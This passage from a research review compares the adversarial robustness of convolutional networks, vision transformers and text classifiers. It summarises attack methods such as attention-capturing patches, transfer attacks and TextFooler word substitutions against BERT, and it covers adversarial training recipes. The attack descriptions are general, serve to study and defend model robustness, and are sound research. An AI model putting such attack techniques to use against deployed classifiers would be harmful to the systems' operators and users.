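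The case for underflow is stronger at the output layer, where Yu and Xu had already studied it in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023). Every path from the usual loss back to the pixels passes through the final softmax. If the correct label's score leads by more than the underflow threshold, the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so it could have used a tiny but accurate gradient, but it can't use a zero. Yu and Xu also point out that underflow cannot explain every failure, since many score gaps are below the threshold. Rounding errors also contribute. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) again identifies underflow and rounding as key sources of error, but it too concerns the loss at the output, a problem that CNNs and transformers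 share.

Language models also apply softmax in every attention block, so saturation could weaken gradient-based attacks on them too. Jain and Dutta tested only image models, so their three-point figure does not show how large the effect would be in text.

### A hypothesis about adversarial training

ViTs are harder to train adversarially than CNNs and usually need precautions such as pretraining and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient. Jain and Dutta suggest that large attention scores cause this difficulty. If the scores weaken the attack used in training, the model learns from adversarial examples that are too easy.

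To counter this, Jain and Dutta recomputed the scaling factors every few epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.14% to 56.61% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.78% to 27.71% on CIFAR-100, and training took about 1% longer. When they rescaled the finished CIFAR-10 model again, its accuracy under PGD-100 fell by only 0.34 points, compared with 4.88 points for the model trained without this method. These results fit the hypothesis that the training attack had been too weak. They do not show that underflow makes training unstable, because all the experiments kept pretraining and gradient clipping.

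### Patches that capture attention

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found a weakness specific to dot-product attention. Their attacker can replace one small square of the image with anything but cannot change the rest. They placed a 16 by 16 pixel square, which covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image, so that it filled exactly one of the 196 patches that a ViT processes.

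Ordinary PGD makes poor use of such a square. The output of an attention layer is A·X·W, where A holds the attention weights, X the token vectors and W the value matrix. By the product rule, a small change to the input changes the output by

(change in A)·X·W + A·(change in X)·W

Lovisotto and colleagues found that in ViTs the gradient term through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term through the values. PGD therefore works mainly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant. Like Jain and Dutta, they attribute the difference to the softmax, but their own explanation requires only saturation, not underflow.

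A larger change to one key can nevertheless redirect almost all attention to it. Suppose that all queries lie near the point (3, 0) and all keys near (−3, 0). Every dot product is then about −9, and attention spreads evenly. If the attacker moves one key to (0, 0), its score rises to 0 and its weight becomes e⁹, or about 8,100, times that of any other key. With 196 keys, it then receives about 98% of every query's attention. A convolution does not have this weakness because its weights are fixed.

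This kind of capture is easier when the query and key matrices are large, the vectors have many components, and the average input is far from zero, which separates the queries and keys into distinct clusters. Trained transformers tend to meet all three conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, for instance, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 61 after.

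The Attention-Fool attack adds to the usual loss a term that rewards high attention scores between the queries and the attacked patch's key. This term uses the scores before the softmax, so saturation does not suppress its gradient. One variant targets only the query of the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches and that the model uses to predict the label. The table shows robust accuracy for this variant on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients.

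| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD + attention term | PGD with momentum | PGD with momentum + attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The attention term makes the attack stronger, but ViT-B was already far less robust than the ResNet under plain PGD. Momentum alone helped the attacker about as much as the attention term did on ViT-B, and much more on DeiT-B. DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training procedure, so the large difference between them must come mostly from training. The square was in the top left corner, which also favoured the CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a square in the centre could affect a CNN more.

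The effect of attention is clearer in DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a CNN to a transformer. In one version of DETR, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels near the corner lowered mean average precision, the usual score for detectors (0 to 100), from 54.4 to 31.8 with the usual loss, and to 2.1 with the attention term added. An attack that targeted only the attention scores in the first transformer layer, without using the model's output, did equally well. Lovisotto and colleagues left objects that mostly overlapped the patch out of the score, so the patch was suppressing detections elsewhere in the picture. The effect varied between versions, and the score of another fell only to 21.0.

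### Transferability between CNNs and ViTs

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can use adversarial examples made on another model, but Mahmood and colleagues found in 2021 that these often did not transfer between CNNs and ViTs. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, tried three gradient-based attacks and reported the highest success rate. The table shows some of their ImageNet results at a budget of about 16/255. BiT models are ResNet-style CNNs pretrained on a larger collection of images.

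| Adversarial examples made on | Success on ViT-L/16 | Success on BiT-152x4 | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 27.4% | 44.0% |
| BiT-50x1 | 8.4% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% |

Attacks transferred more easily from ViTs to ResNets than from ResNets to ViTs. Architecture cannot be the only reason transfer rates were low, because examples made on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, although both are CNNs. Image size also mattered, since examples made on ViT-L/16 with 224-pixel images fooled the 512-pixel version of the same model only 64.5% of the time.

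Because attacks transfer poorly between ViTs and CNNs, one possible defence is to pick one of the two at random for each image. If an attack always fools the ViT but fools the CNN 26.3% of the time, it succeeds on average in about 63% of attempts. Mahmood and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows both models can do better. Their Self-Attention Gradient Attack adds the two models' gradients, weighting the ViT's gradient by its attention map. It succeeded in 74.0% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

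Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, argued that adversarial examples transfer poorly from ViTs to other models because the attacks are weak. A standard attack uses only the class token from the last block, so they applied the model's final classifier to the class token after every block and attacked all these predictions together. They also trained small modules for one epoch to make the earlier tokens easier for the classifier to use. With DeiT-B as the source and a ResNet-152 as the target, attacking the extra predictions raised PGD's success rate from 25.56% to 32.84%, and adding the modules raised it to 49.10%. The modules contain a convolutional block, so part of the gain on CNNs may come from making the source model more like its targets.

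A stronger starting attack, which randomly transforms the image at each step, went from 59.14% to 84.92% on the same pair of models. The 2021 figures therefore partly reflect the attacks available at the time. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports a further average gain of 10.5% from ViTs to CNNs over one earlier method, but only 2.3% over another. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average success rate of 93.58% across CNNs and other transformers for attacks made on DeiT-B with a budget of 16/255.

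*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that, for every method compared, attacks made on Inception-v3, a CNN, still fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than attacks made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3. This suggests that an attacker who has to guess the target's architecture would do better to start from a transformer.

Attacks that do not use gradients can also transfer between architectures. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) searches for natural-looking changes to an image by querying a model. The resulting images transferred more reliably than those of comparable query-based attacks to CNNs, transformers and state-space models, a newer type of sequence model.

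## Convolutional networks and transformers compared after adversarial training on images

Standard white-box attacks at the usual budgets defeat both normally trained ViTs and CNNs, so these attacks don't show which architecture is more robust. Researchers have found differences by shrinking the budget until the models classify some attacked images correctly, or by adversarially training both architectures first. The two tests can rank the architectures differently, which explains much of the dispute over whether transformers are more robust.

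### The first claims for transformers

Shao and colleagues argued in 2021 that ViTs resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs. They ran AutoAttack with small perturbations on 1,000 ImageNet images against publicly available models, most of which had no adversarial training. The most robust ViT kept 59.8% accuracy, well above every CNN tested.

They traced the difference to fine detail in the images. To test this, they took the perturbation δ that PGD had found for an image x and computed

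x′ = x + IDCT( DCT(δ) ⊙ M )

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) splits δ into patterns that range from coarse to fine. M is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some patterns and deletes the others, and IDCT turns the remainder back into pixels. ViTs withstood perturbations made of fine patterns better than CNNs. Shao and colleagues think this is because CNNs learn to rely on fine patterns in images that happen to correlate with certain labels, and an attacker can alter those patterns without anyone noticing.

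Hybrid models seemed to support this view. Adding convolutional blocks to a ViT raised its accuracy on clean images but lowered its robustness. The larger of two versions of T2T-ViT, a hybrid that merges neighbouring patches step by step, had a robust accuracy of 20.8%, compared with 12.9% for the smaller one. However, it had about three times as many parameters as well as ten more transformer blocks. Among pure transformers, the smaller ViT-S/16 was more robust than ViT-B/16, so extra attention layers do not always help.

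ViTs also did better under a form of randomised smoothing in which a trained denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the model votes. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. Gradient masking can't explain this result, because the certificate comes from counting votes, not from a failed attack. But each model had its own denoiser, so the radius also depends on how well that denoiser worked.

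Bhojanapalli and colleagues made a related claim in the same year, mainly about natural changes to images. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that Bhojanapalli's group found transformers pretrained on enough data were much more robust than CNNs to noise, blur and images in which an object's texture conflicts with its shape.

Bai and colleagues objected that both comparisons had changed more than the architecture. A typical pairing compared ViT-B, which has about 86 million parameters, with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. The training data, number of epochs and data augmentation (random changes to training images) often differed too. Data alone cannot explain Shao and colleagues' result, because two of their CNNs were pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images and their ViTs on only 14 million. But those two CNNs were small, so the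 difference in model size could still have contributed to the result.

### A matched comparison

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and accuracy on clean images was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, accuracy was 17.8% for ResNet-50 and 22.1% for DeiT-S. At the standard budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

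The small lead at 0.001 has little practical meaning. A perturbation of that size is only a quarter of the step between neighbouring stored colour values, so rounding the attacked image to whole values would erase it.

After adversarial training at 4/255, the transformer seemed to be clearly ahead:

| Model | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
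| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The middle row shows that replacing ReLU with GELU in the ResNet closed the whole nine-point gap. ReLU is the usual activation function in CNNs, while transformers normally use GELU, which multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, while the slope of GELU rises gradually, from about 0.42 at x = −0.1 to about 0.58 at x = 0.1.

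Following earlier work, Bai and colleagues argue that the jump in slope weakens adversarial training. A likely reason is that their training attack takes a single step, guided by the gradient at the starting point. If many slopes jump along the way, that gradient poorly predicts the loss at the end of the step, so the model trains on weaker adversarial examples.

However, the two architectures used different augmentation and different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without strong augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%. ResNet-50 with GELU reached 40.27% with that recipe, so the CNN would have been about eight points ahead if both had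 used it. Conversely, ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation.

Shao and colleagues defend comparing models that their designers had tuned separately, because a single common setting may suit one architecture better than another. Their objection is sound, but comparing separately tuned models brings back the differences in size and data that Bai and colleagues had removed. The tie at 35.5% therefore means that two models of similar size, each trained with a recipe that worked for it, ended up equally robust.

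### The same pattern with patches

Bai and colleagues also tested normally trained models with the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes optimised pieces of texture over at most 10% of the picture. With four patches, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 19.7%.

They suspected that data augmentation explained the difference, because DeiT-S had trained with three strong kinds and ResNet-50 with none. RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. CutMix closely resembles a patch attack, and training with CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under patch attack to 49.1%. Adding RandAugment raised it to 52.4%, which was better than the transformer. When the attack used ten patches, this ResNet still led by 5.6 points, at 34.5%.

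ResNet-50 had an advantage because its augmentations could be chosen from eight combinations, while DeiT-S used only its default. In the fairest comparison, with the same three augmentations as DeiT-S, ResNet-50 reached 48.6%, still about equal to the transformer. This attack does not target the attention scores, but Lovisotto and colleagues' patches do, and they can exploit a weakness that CNNs lack.

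With matched training, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' early conclusion about natural changes held up better than Shao and colleagues' conclusion about attacks. DeiT-S led by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, which contains images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, and by 9.0 points on a set of unusually difficult natural photographs. Bai and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the architecture.

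### A second matched comparison with the opposite ranking

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also aligned the training of their models but reached the opposite of both conclusions. They compared 49 architectures on ImageNet, each trained for 100 epochs with the same schedule and light augmentation. Transformers were the most robust to adversarial attacks, followed by MLP-Mixers, which combine patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention, and then CNNs. On natural corruptions, the CNNs did better than the transformers.

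The adversarial ranking covers models with normal training, so it does not contradict Bai and colleagues. ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% against a combination of attacks at the smallest budgets (0.5/255 in the ℓ∞ norm), 0.06% at the middle budgets (2/255) and zero at the largest (8/255). Bai and colleagues had also found the transformer ahead at a tiny budget and no difference at a standard one.

Even at small budgets, the ranking depended on the budget and the attack. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under the one-step fast gradient sign method. Tang and colleagues also measured one minus the attack success rate, which differs from robust accuracy. One of their adversarially trained ViTs scored 75.8% on this measure but classified only 74.7% of clean images correctly.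 Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so their measure apparently leaves out images that the model already got wrong. Leaving these out favors models with low clean accuracy, which the transformers in this study tended to have.

The transformers had low clean accuracy because the common recipe suited them poorly. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% with that recipe and 75.1% with one designed for ViTs. The ViT recipe also raised its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 41.5, about the same as the 41.4 of a ResNet-50 trained with the common recipe. Much of the CNNs' lead on natural corruptions may therefore come from the common recipe's light augmentation. However, the ViT recipe lowered ViT-B/16's score against the smallest attacks from 22.3% to 18.7%.

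Differences among the CNNs were as large as many differences between the two families. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same number of parameters and similar clean accuracy, but scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255. Swin, which uses windowed attention, behaved more like the CNNs than like the other transformers. Comparing one CNN with one ViT is therefore weak evidence about the two families.

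### What ViTs need for adversarial training

Adversarial training can fail when it uses the ordinary ViT training recipe. Bai and colleagues' first adversarially trained DeiT-S had only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard to learn from. When they instead started with weak augmentation and strengthened it over the first ten epochs, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

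Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, left out the strong augmentation altogether. They first tried all sixteen combinations of four strong augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes. Using none gave 39.2% accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack, while using all four gave 35.4%. Clean accuracy was 66.8% with none and 56.6% with all four.

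Three changes were added one at a time to the training of XCiT-S12 on the full ImageNet dataset. XCiT is a transformer variant that computes attention between the components of the token vectors instead of between positions.

| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + perturbation budget rises over ten epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
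| + light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + ten times more weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay helped because it replaced some of the regularising effect of the missing augmentation.

Their recipe also helped a CNN, ConvNeXt-T, which is a modernised ResNet that borrows several features from transformers. It collapsed to 0.08% with strong augmentation but reached 44.44% with the new recipe. DeiT-S improved from 32.7% to 37.9%. Adversarial training can therefore be unstable in models without attention too, and the CNN gained more from the new recipe than DeiT-S did. The new DeiT-S figure is also higher than the 35.5% at which Bai and colleagues found it tied with a ResNet, but Debenedetti and colleagues took the ResNet's figure from that earlier work and did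 not retune its recipe.

Part of the gain came from stronger attacks during training. With so many images, it was practical to run only one or two attack steps per image, and these short attacks were more effective against XCiT trained with the light recipe. This fits Jain and Dutta's suggestion that weak training attacks limit ViTs' robustness, though they blame large attention scores and softmax underflow instead of augmentation.

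Debenedetti and colleagues also checked whether AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, reaching about 0% at 16/255. At 4/255, the model still classified 2,345 of 5,000 images correctly after the two PGD variants. The optimisation-based attack then fooled it on one more image, and the attack that only queries the model fooled it on none. If the model had been masking its gradients, the query-based attack would probably have found more adversarial examples.

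### Conflicting advice on pretraining, augmentation and optimisers

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used smaller datasets and a larger perturbation budget of 8/255. They found two measures almost indispensable, one of which was clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1. Without clipping, ViT-B's gradients exploded at the start of training, and the model ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than random guessing. With clipping, it reached 48.33% under AutoAttack. Swin-B could train without clipping and gained less than half a point from it on CIFAR-10, and CNNs gained almost nothing.

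The other measure was to start from a model already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. Without this pretraining, ViT-B classified only about 30% of its attacked training images correctly, so it was failing to fit even its training data. Pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K did not help further.

Mo and colleagues partly disagree with Debenedetti and colleagues about augmentation. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, CutMix and MixUp made ViT-B more robust, and only RandAugment harmed it. They also preferred SGD to AdamW, whereas Bai and colleagues had found that SGD hurt DeiT-S. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B reached 49.06% with SGD and 46.76% with AdamW under the same learning-rate schedule.

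The starting weights may explain these disagreements, since Mo and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) gives direct evidence that they affect whether strong augmentation helps. Adversarial training of ConvNeXt with strong augmentation failed from random weights, but the same augmentation raised the robust accuracy of a pretrained ConvNeXt-T from 41.6% to 46.5%. Singh and colleagues found that ViTs need longer training to benefit, as ViT-S hardly gained in 50 epochs (39.1% to 39.2%) but reached 44.0% after 300. On ImageNet, then, strong augmentation tends to harm adversarial training from random weights, while pretrained models can use it with little loss and sometimes a clear gain.

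In Mo and colleagues' comparison, which architecture did better depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 49.02% and Swin-Ti, a transformer of similar size, reached 43.98%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at higher resolution, Swin-Ti reached 71.8% and ResNet-50 61.0%. Mo and colleagues suggest that ViTs adapt poorly to CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images. But they trained the transformers with their improved recipe and the CNNs with the default one, so tuning may partly explain Swin-Ti's lead on Imagenette.

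### ConvNeXt, ViT and the convolutional stem

Singh and colleagues made the comparison fairer by replacing the older ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt. They also changed the stem, the first part of the network. The usual patch stem processes each square of the image separately, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with a few small, overlapping convolutions. In ViT-S, the convolutional stem adds fewer than a million parameters to about 22 million.

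They trained all models against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and also tested them against ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Theirs was 2, which let the attacker change four colour values from 0 to 1, or spread smaller changes over many more. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the perturbation's absolute values, and theirs was 75. These tests matter because a real attacker may use a different kind of perturbation from the one the defender trained against.

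| Model with convolutional stem | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 (unseen) | ℓ1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

ConvNeXt led by about 1.5 points at both sizes on the perturbations used in training. The ViTs led on unseen perturbations, by about two points for the small models and seven to nine for the large ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

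They also retested the adversarially trained pair from Bai and colleagues. On ℓ∞ attacks, the kind both models had trained on, accuracy was again close, at 35.5% for the ResNet-50 and 36.6% for the transformer. The transformer did much better on attacks unseen in training, with 41.4% against the ResNet's 18.2% on ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% against 3.9% on ℓ1 attacks.

Not all convolutional networks share this weakness of the ResNet. In the same tests, Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, which has a patch stem, kept 45.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks, at least matching the transformer. The training recipe mattered here too. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, strong augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3.

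A convolutional stem raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of adversarially trained ViT-S by 2.6 to 5.2 points in every version of the recipe that Singh and colleagues tried. This is surprising because Shao and colleagues found that convolutional blocks make ViTs less robust. However, most of the models in that study were trained normally, and the perturbations were tiny. Adversarial training may stop the model from relying on the fragile fine patterns that convolutions otherwise help it pick up, but neither study tests this directly.

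### Current standing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In April 2026, CNNs were still well ahead of transformers for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial defences. The top model was a WideResNet-94-16, a deep and very wide ResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, which had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best transformer, Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-L12, ranked 44th with 57.58%. A WideResNet also ranked first on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with 42.67% under AutoAttack.

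These rankings exaggerate the advantage of CNNs. The XCiT dates from 2022 and was trained without synthetic images, while many of the CNNs above it used them. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViTs on real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million synthetic ones generated by a diffusion model. Their ViT-L/2, which splits each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Both figures exceed the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, which did not list these models in April 2026.

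Synthetic data made the ViTs much more robust. In a shorter run, the smaller ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on real images and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic. This supports the view that ViTs had lagged on CIFAR-10 mainly because they had too little data.

The record itself is weaker evidence about architecture, because ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs and the WideResNet-70-16 that Wu and colleagues compare it with trained for 2,000. After 2,000 epochs each, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% and the WideResNet 70.69%, a difference of 62 images in a test set of 10,000. Wu and colleagues had also adjusted the balance between clean and robust accuracy to suit the ViT. With the setting that earlier work had chosen for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%. Still, ViT-B/2 matched the WideResNet's robustness with only about a third as many parameters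 and little more than half the computation per image.

The ViT's result also depended on the optimiser. ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% accuracy on clean images with the newer Lion optimiser but only 75.06% with SGD, for which Wu and colleagues reported no robust accuracy. A smaller WideResNet had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack with either optimiser (67.31% and 67.42%). Mo and colleagues, by contrast, preferred SGD, but they had started from pretrained models.

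Robust accuracy measured only with AutoAttack can also be too high. The second-ranked entry on RobustBench, a modified version of the leading WideResNet, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. A plain ViT has no such modification to hide its gradients, so Wu and colleagues' result is less likely to be too high, though Jain and Dutta's rescaling would be a useful check.

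On ImageNet, transformers lead CNNs, but by a smaller margin than CNNs lead transformers on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A Swin-L transformer reached 59.56% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 58.48% for a ConvNeXt-L. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) beat the earlier records by a wide margin with a giant ViT, but it also used a far larger training run.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that the early layers of adversarially trained ViTs rely more on relations across the whole image than on local ones. It suggests that this may make them incompatible with hybrid designs that build in CNN-like locality, and it proposes two-stage adversarial training to reduce the conflict. This does not necessarily contradict the benefit of a convolutional stem, which acts before the first attention layer and leaves attention itself unchanged. The paper also describes research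 on ViT robustness as still limited and biased towards CNNs, which is another reason to read the leaderboards with care.

### How much is architecture and how much is recipe

Singh and colleagues tested Isotropic ConvNeXt, a model that comes close to isolating the effect of attention. Like a ViT, it cuts an image into patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, but it uses convolution where the ViT uses attention. The standard ConvNeXt instead shrinks the image in stages. All three models are similar in size. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

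| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| + pretrained start | 41.6% | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| + strong augmentation | 46.5% | 38.5% | 39.2% |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% |
| + convolutional stem | 49.5% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Better training added between 11 and 13 points to each architecture with the stem unchanged. With the patch stem, replacing convolution with attention in the same layout made a difference of at most 0.7 points. The difference was 0.1 points in the top row, which is the cleanest comparison because neither model was pretrained. With the convolutional stem, attention was ahead by 2.2 points after full training.

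The layout mattered more than attention did. ConvNeXt-T beat its isotropic version by 2.7 to 8.0 points, although both use convolution. ConvNeXt-T also has more parameters (28.6 million compared with 22.3 million), which may explain some of the gap.

For the perturbations used in training, the training recipe accounts for most of the differences in published results. Other design choices, such as the layout, stem and activation function, account for much of the rest, and attention itself contributes between zero and about two points. The original nine-point gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 disappeared with a change of activation function. These estimates come from single models, and differences of less than a point could easily change in another training run.

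Attention may matter more for unseen perturbations. In the top row's setting, ViT-S had 35.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, while the isotropic ConvNeXt had only 20.8%. Adding a convolutional stem, a few layers in front of the network, to both models removed this advantage, raising ViT-S to 39.2% and the ConvNeXt to 40.0%. ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by seven to nine points, but Singh and colleagues did not train an isotropic ConvNeXt of that size, so it is unclear whether the lead comes from attention or from the isotropic layout of ViTs.

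Adversarial training works about equally well for convolutional networks and transformers on images, so if it fails on text, attention alone is unlikely to be the reason. Its sensitivity to training settings may be a greater obstacle, because the settings that worked best for one architecture on images often failed for another.

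## Convolutional, recurrent and transformer models compared on text

On images, differences in training explained most of the robustness gap that early studies had attributed to architecture. Comparisons on text have a similar confound, because most of the transformers were pretrained on large text collections, while the convolutional and recurrent networks were not. A recurrent network stores information about the earlier text in a vector called the hidden state. The most common type, the LSTM, has learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

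### Word-substitution attacks

Nobody can change a word by 4/255, so most attacks on text classifiers replace words with near-synonyms. A change counts as small if the text keeps its meaning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define a successful attack on a text x with correct label y as a text x′ for which

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here f is the classifier, Sim scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest score allowed. Usually, a separate neural network turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

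*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduces TextFooler, an attack that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the prediction changes. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, then drops those with a different part of speech and those that lower the similarity score too far. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, TextFooler uses the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

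One film review used to test TextFooler read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM then classified the review as positive.

People gave the original and altered versions of such reviews the same label 92% of the time, so most of the changes preserved the meaning that mattered. Automatic measures of similarity are less reliable. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) searched for substitutes among words with nearby embeddings. One successful attack replaced "U.S." with "China" in a technology story, which the classifier then labelled as world news. The two words have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, but they are not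 synonyms.

### One attack on three architectures

Jin and colleagues ran the TextFooler attack on the same five datasets against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, a 110-million-parameter transformer. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 78.0% → 2.8% (14.3%) | 80.7% → 3.1% (14.9%) | 86.0% → 11.5% (16.7%) |
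| IMDB (long film reviews) | 89.2% → 0.0% (3.5%) | 89.8% → 0.3% (5.1%) | 90.9% → 13.6% (6.1%) |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.8% → 1.1% (8.3%) | 96.0% → 2.1% (10.6%) | 97.0% → 6.6% (13.9%) |
| AG's News (news topics) | 91.5% → 1.5% (15.2%) | 91.3% → 3.8% (18.6%) | 94.2% → 12.5% (22.0%) |
| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 96.7% → 15.9% (11.0%) | 94.0% → 16.4% (10.1%) | 97.8% → 19.3% (11.7%) |

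Under attack, BERT kept 3 to 13 points more accuracy than the better of the other two models, and the attack had to change more words to fool it. In an IMDB review of average length, it changed about 13 words for BERT and 7 or 8 for the CNN. Still, BERT did worse than random guessing on every dataset, so its advantage has little practical value against this attack.

The advantage disappeared on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, while that of two older recurrent models fell from 84.3% to 3.5% and from 86.5% to 5.1%. The attack changed about 18% of the words for each model.

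Few adversarial examples transferred between the models on IMDB. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the CNN, almost the same as its accuracy on ordinary reviews. The CNN correctly classified 84.1% of those that had fooled BERT. Transfer between CNNs and vision transformers was also often weak, and examples again transferred better from the transformer to the CNN.

These percentages depend heavily on the rules of the attack. When Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on AG's News and, among other restrictions, let it change at most 30% of the words, BERT kept 19.1% accuracy instead of 12.5%. Results from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking architectures.

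### The pretraining confound

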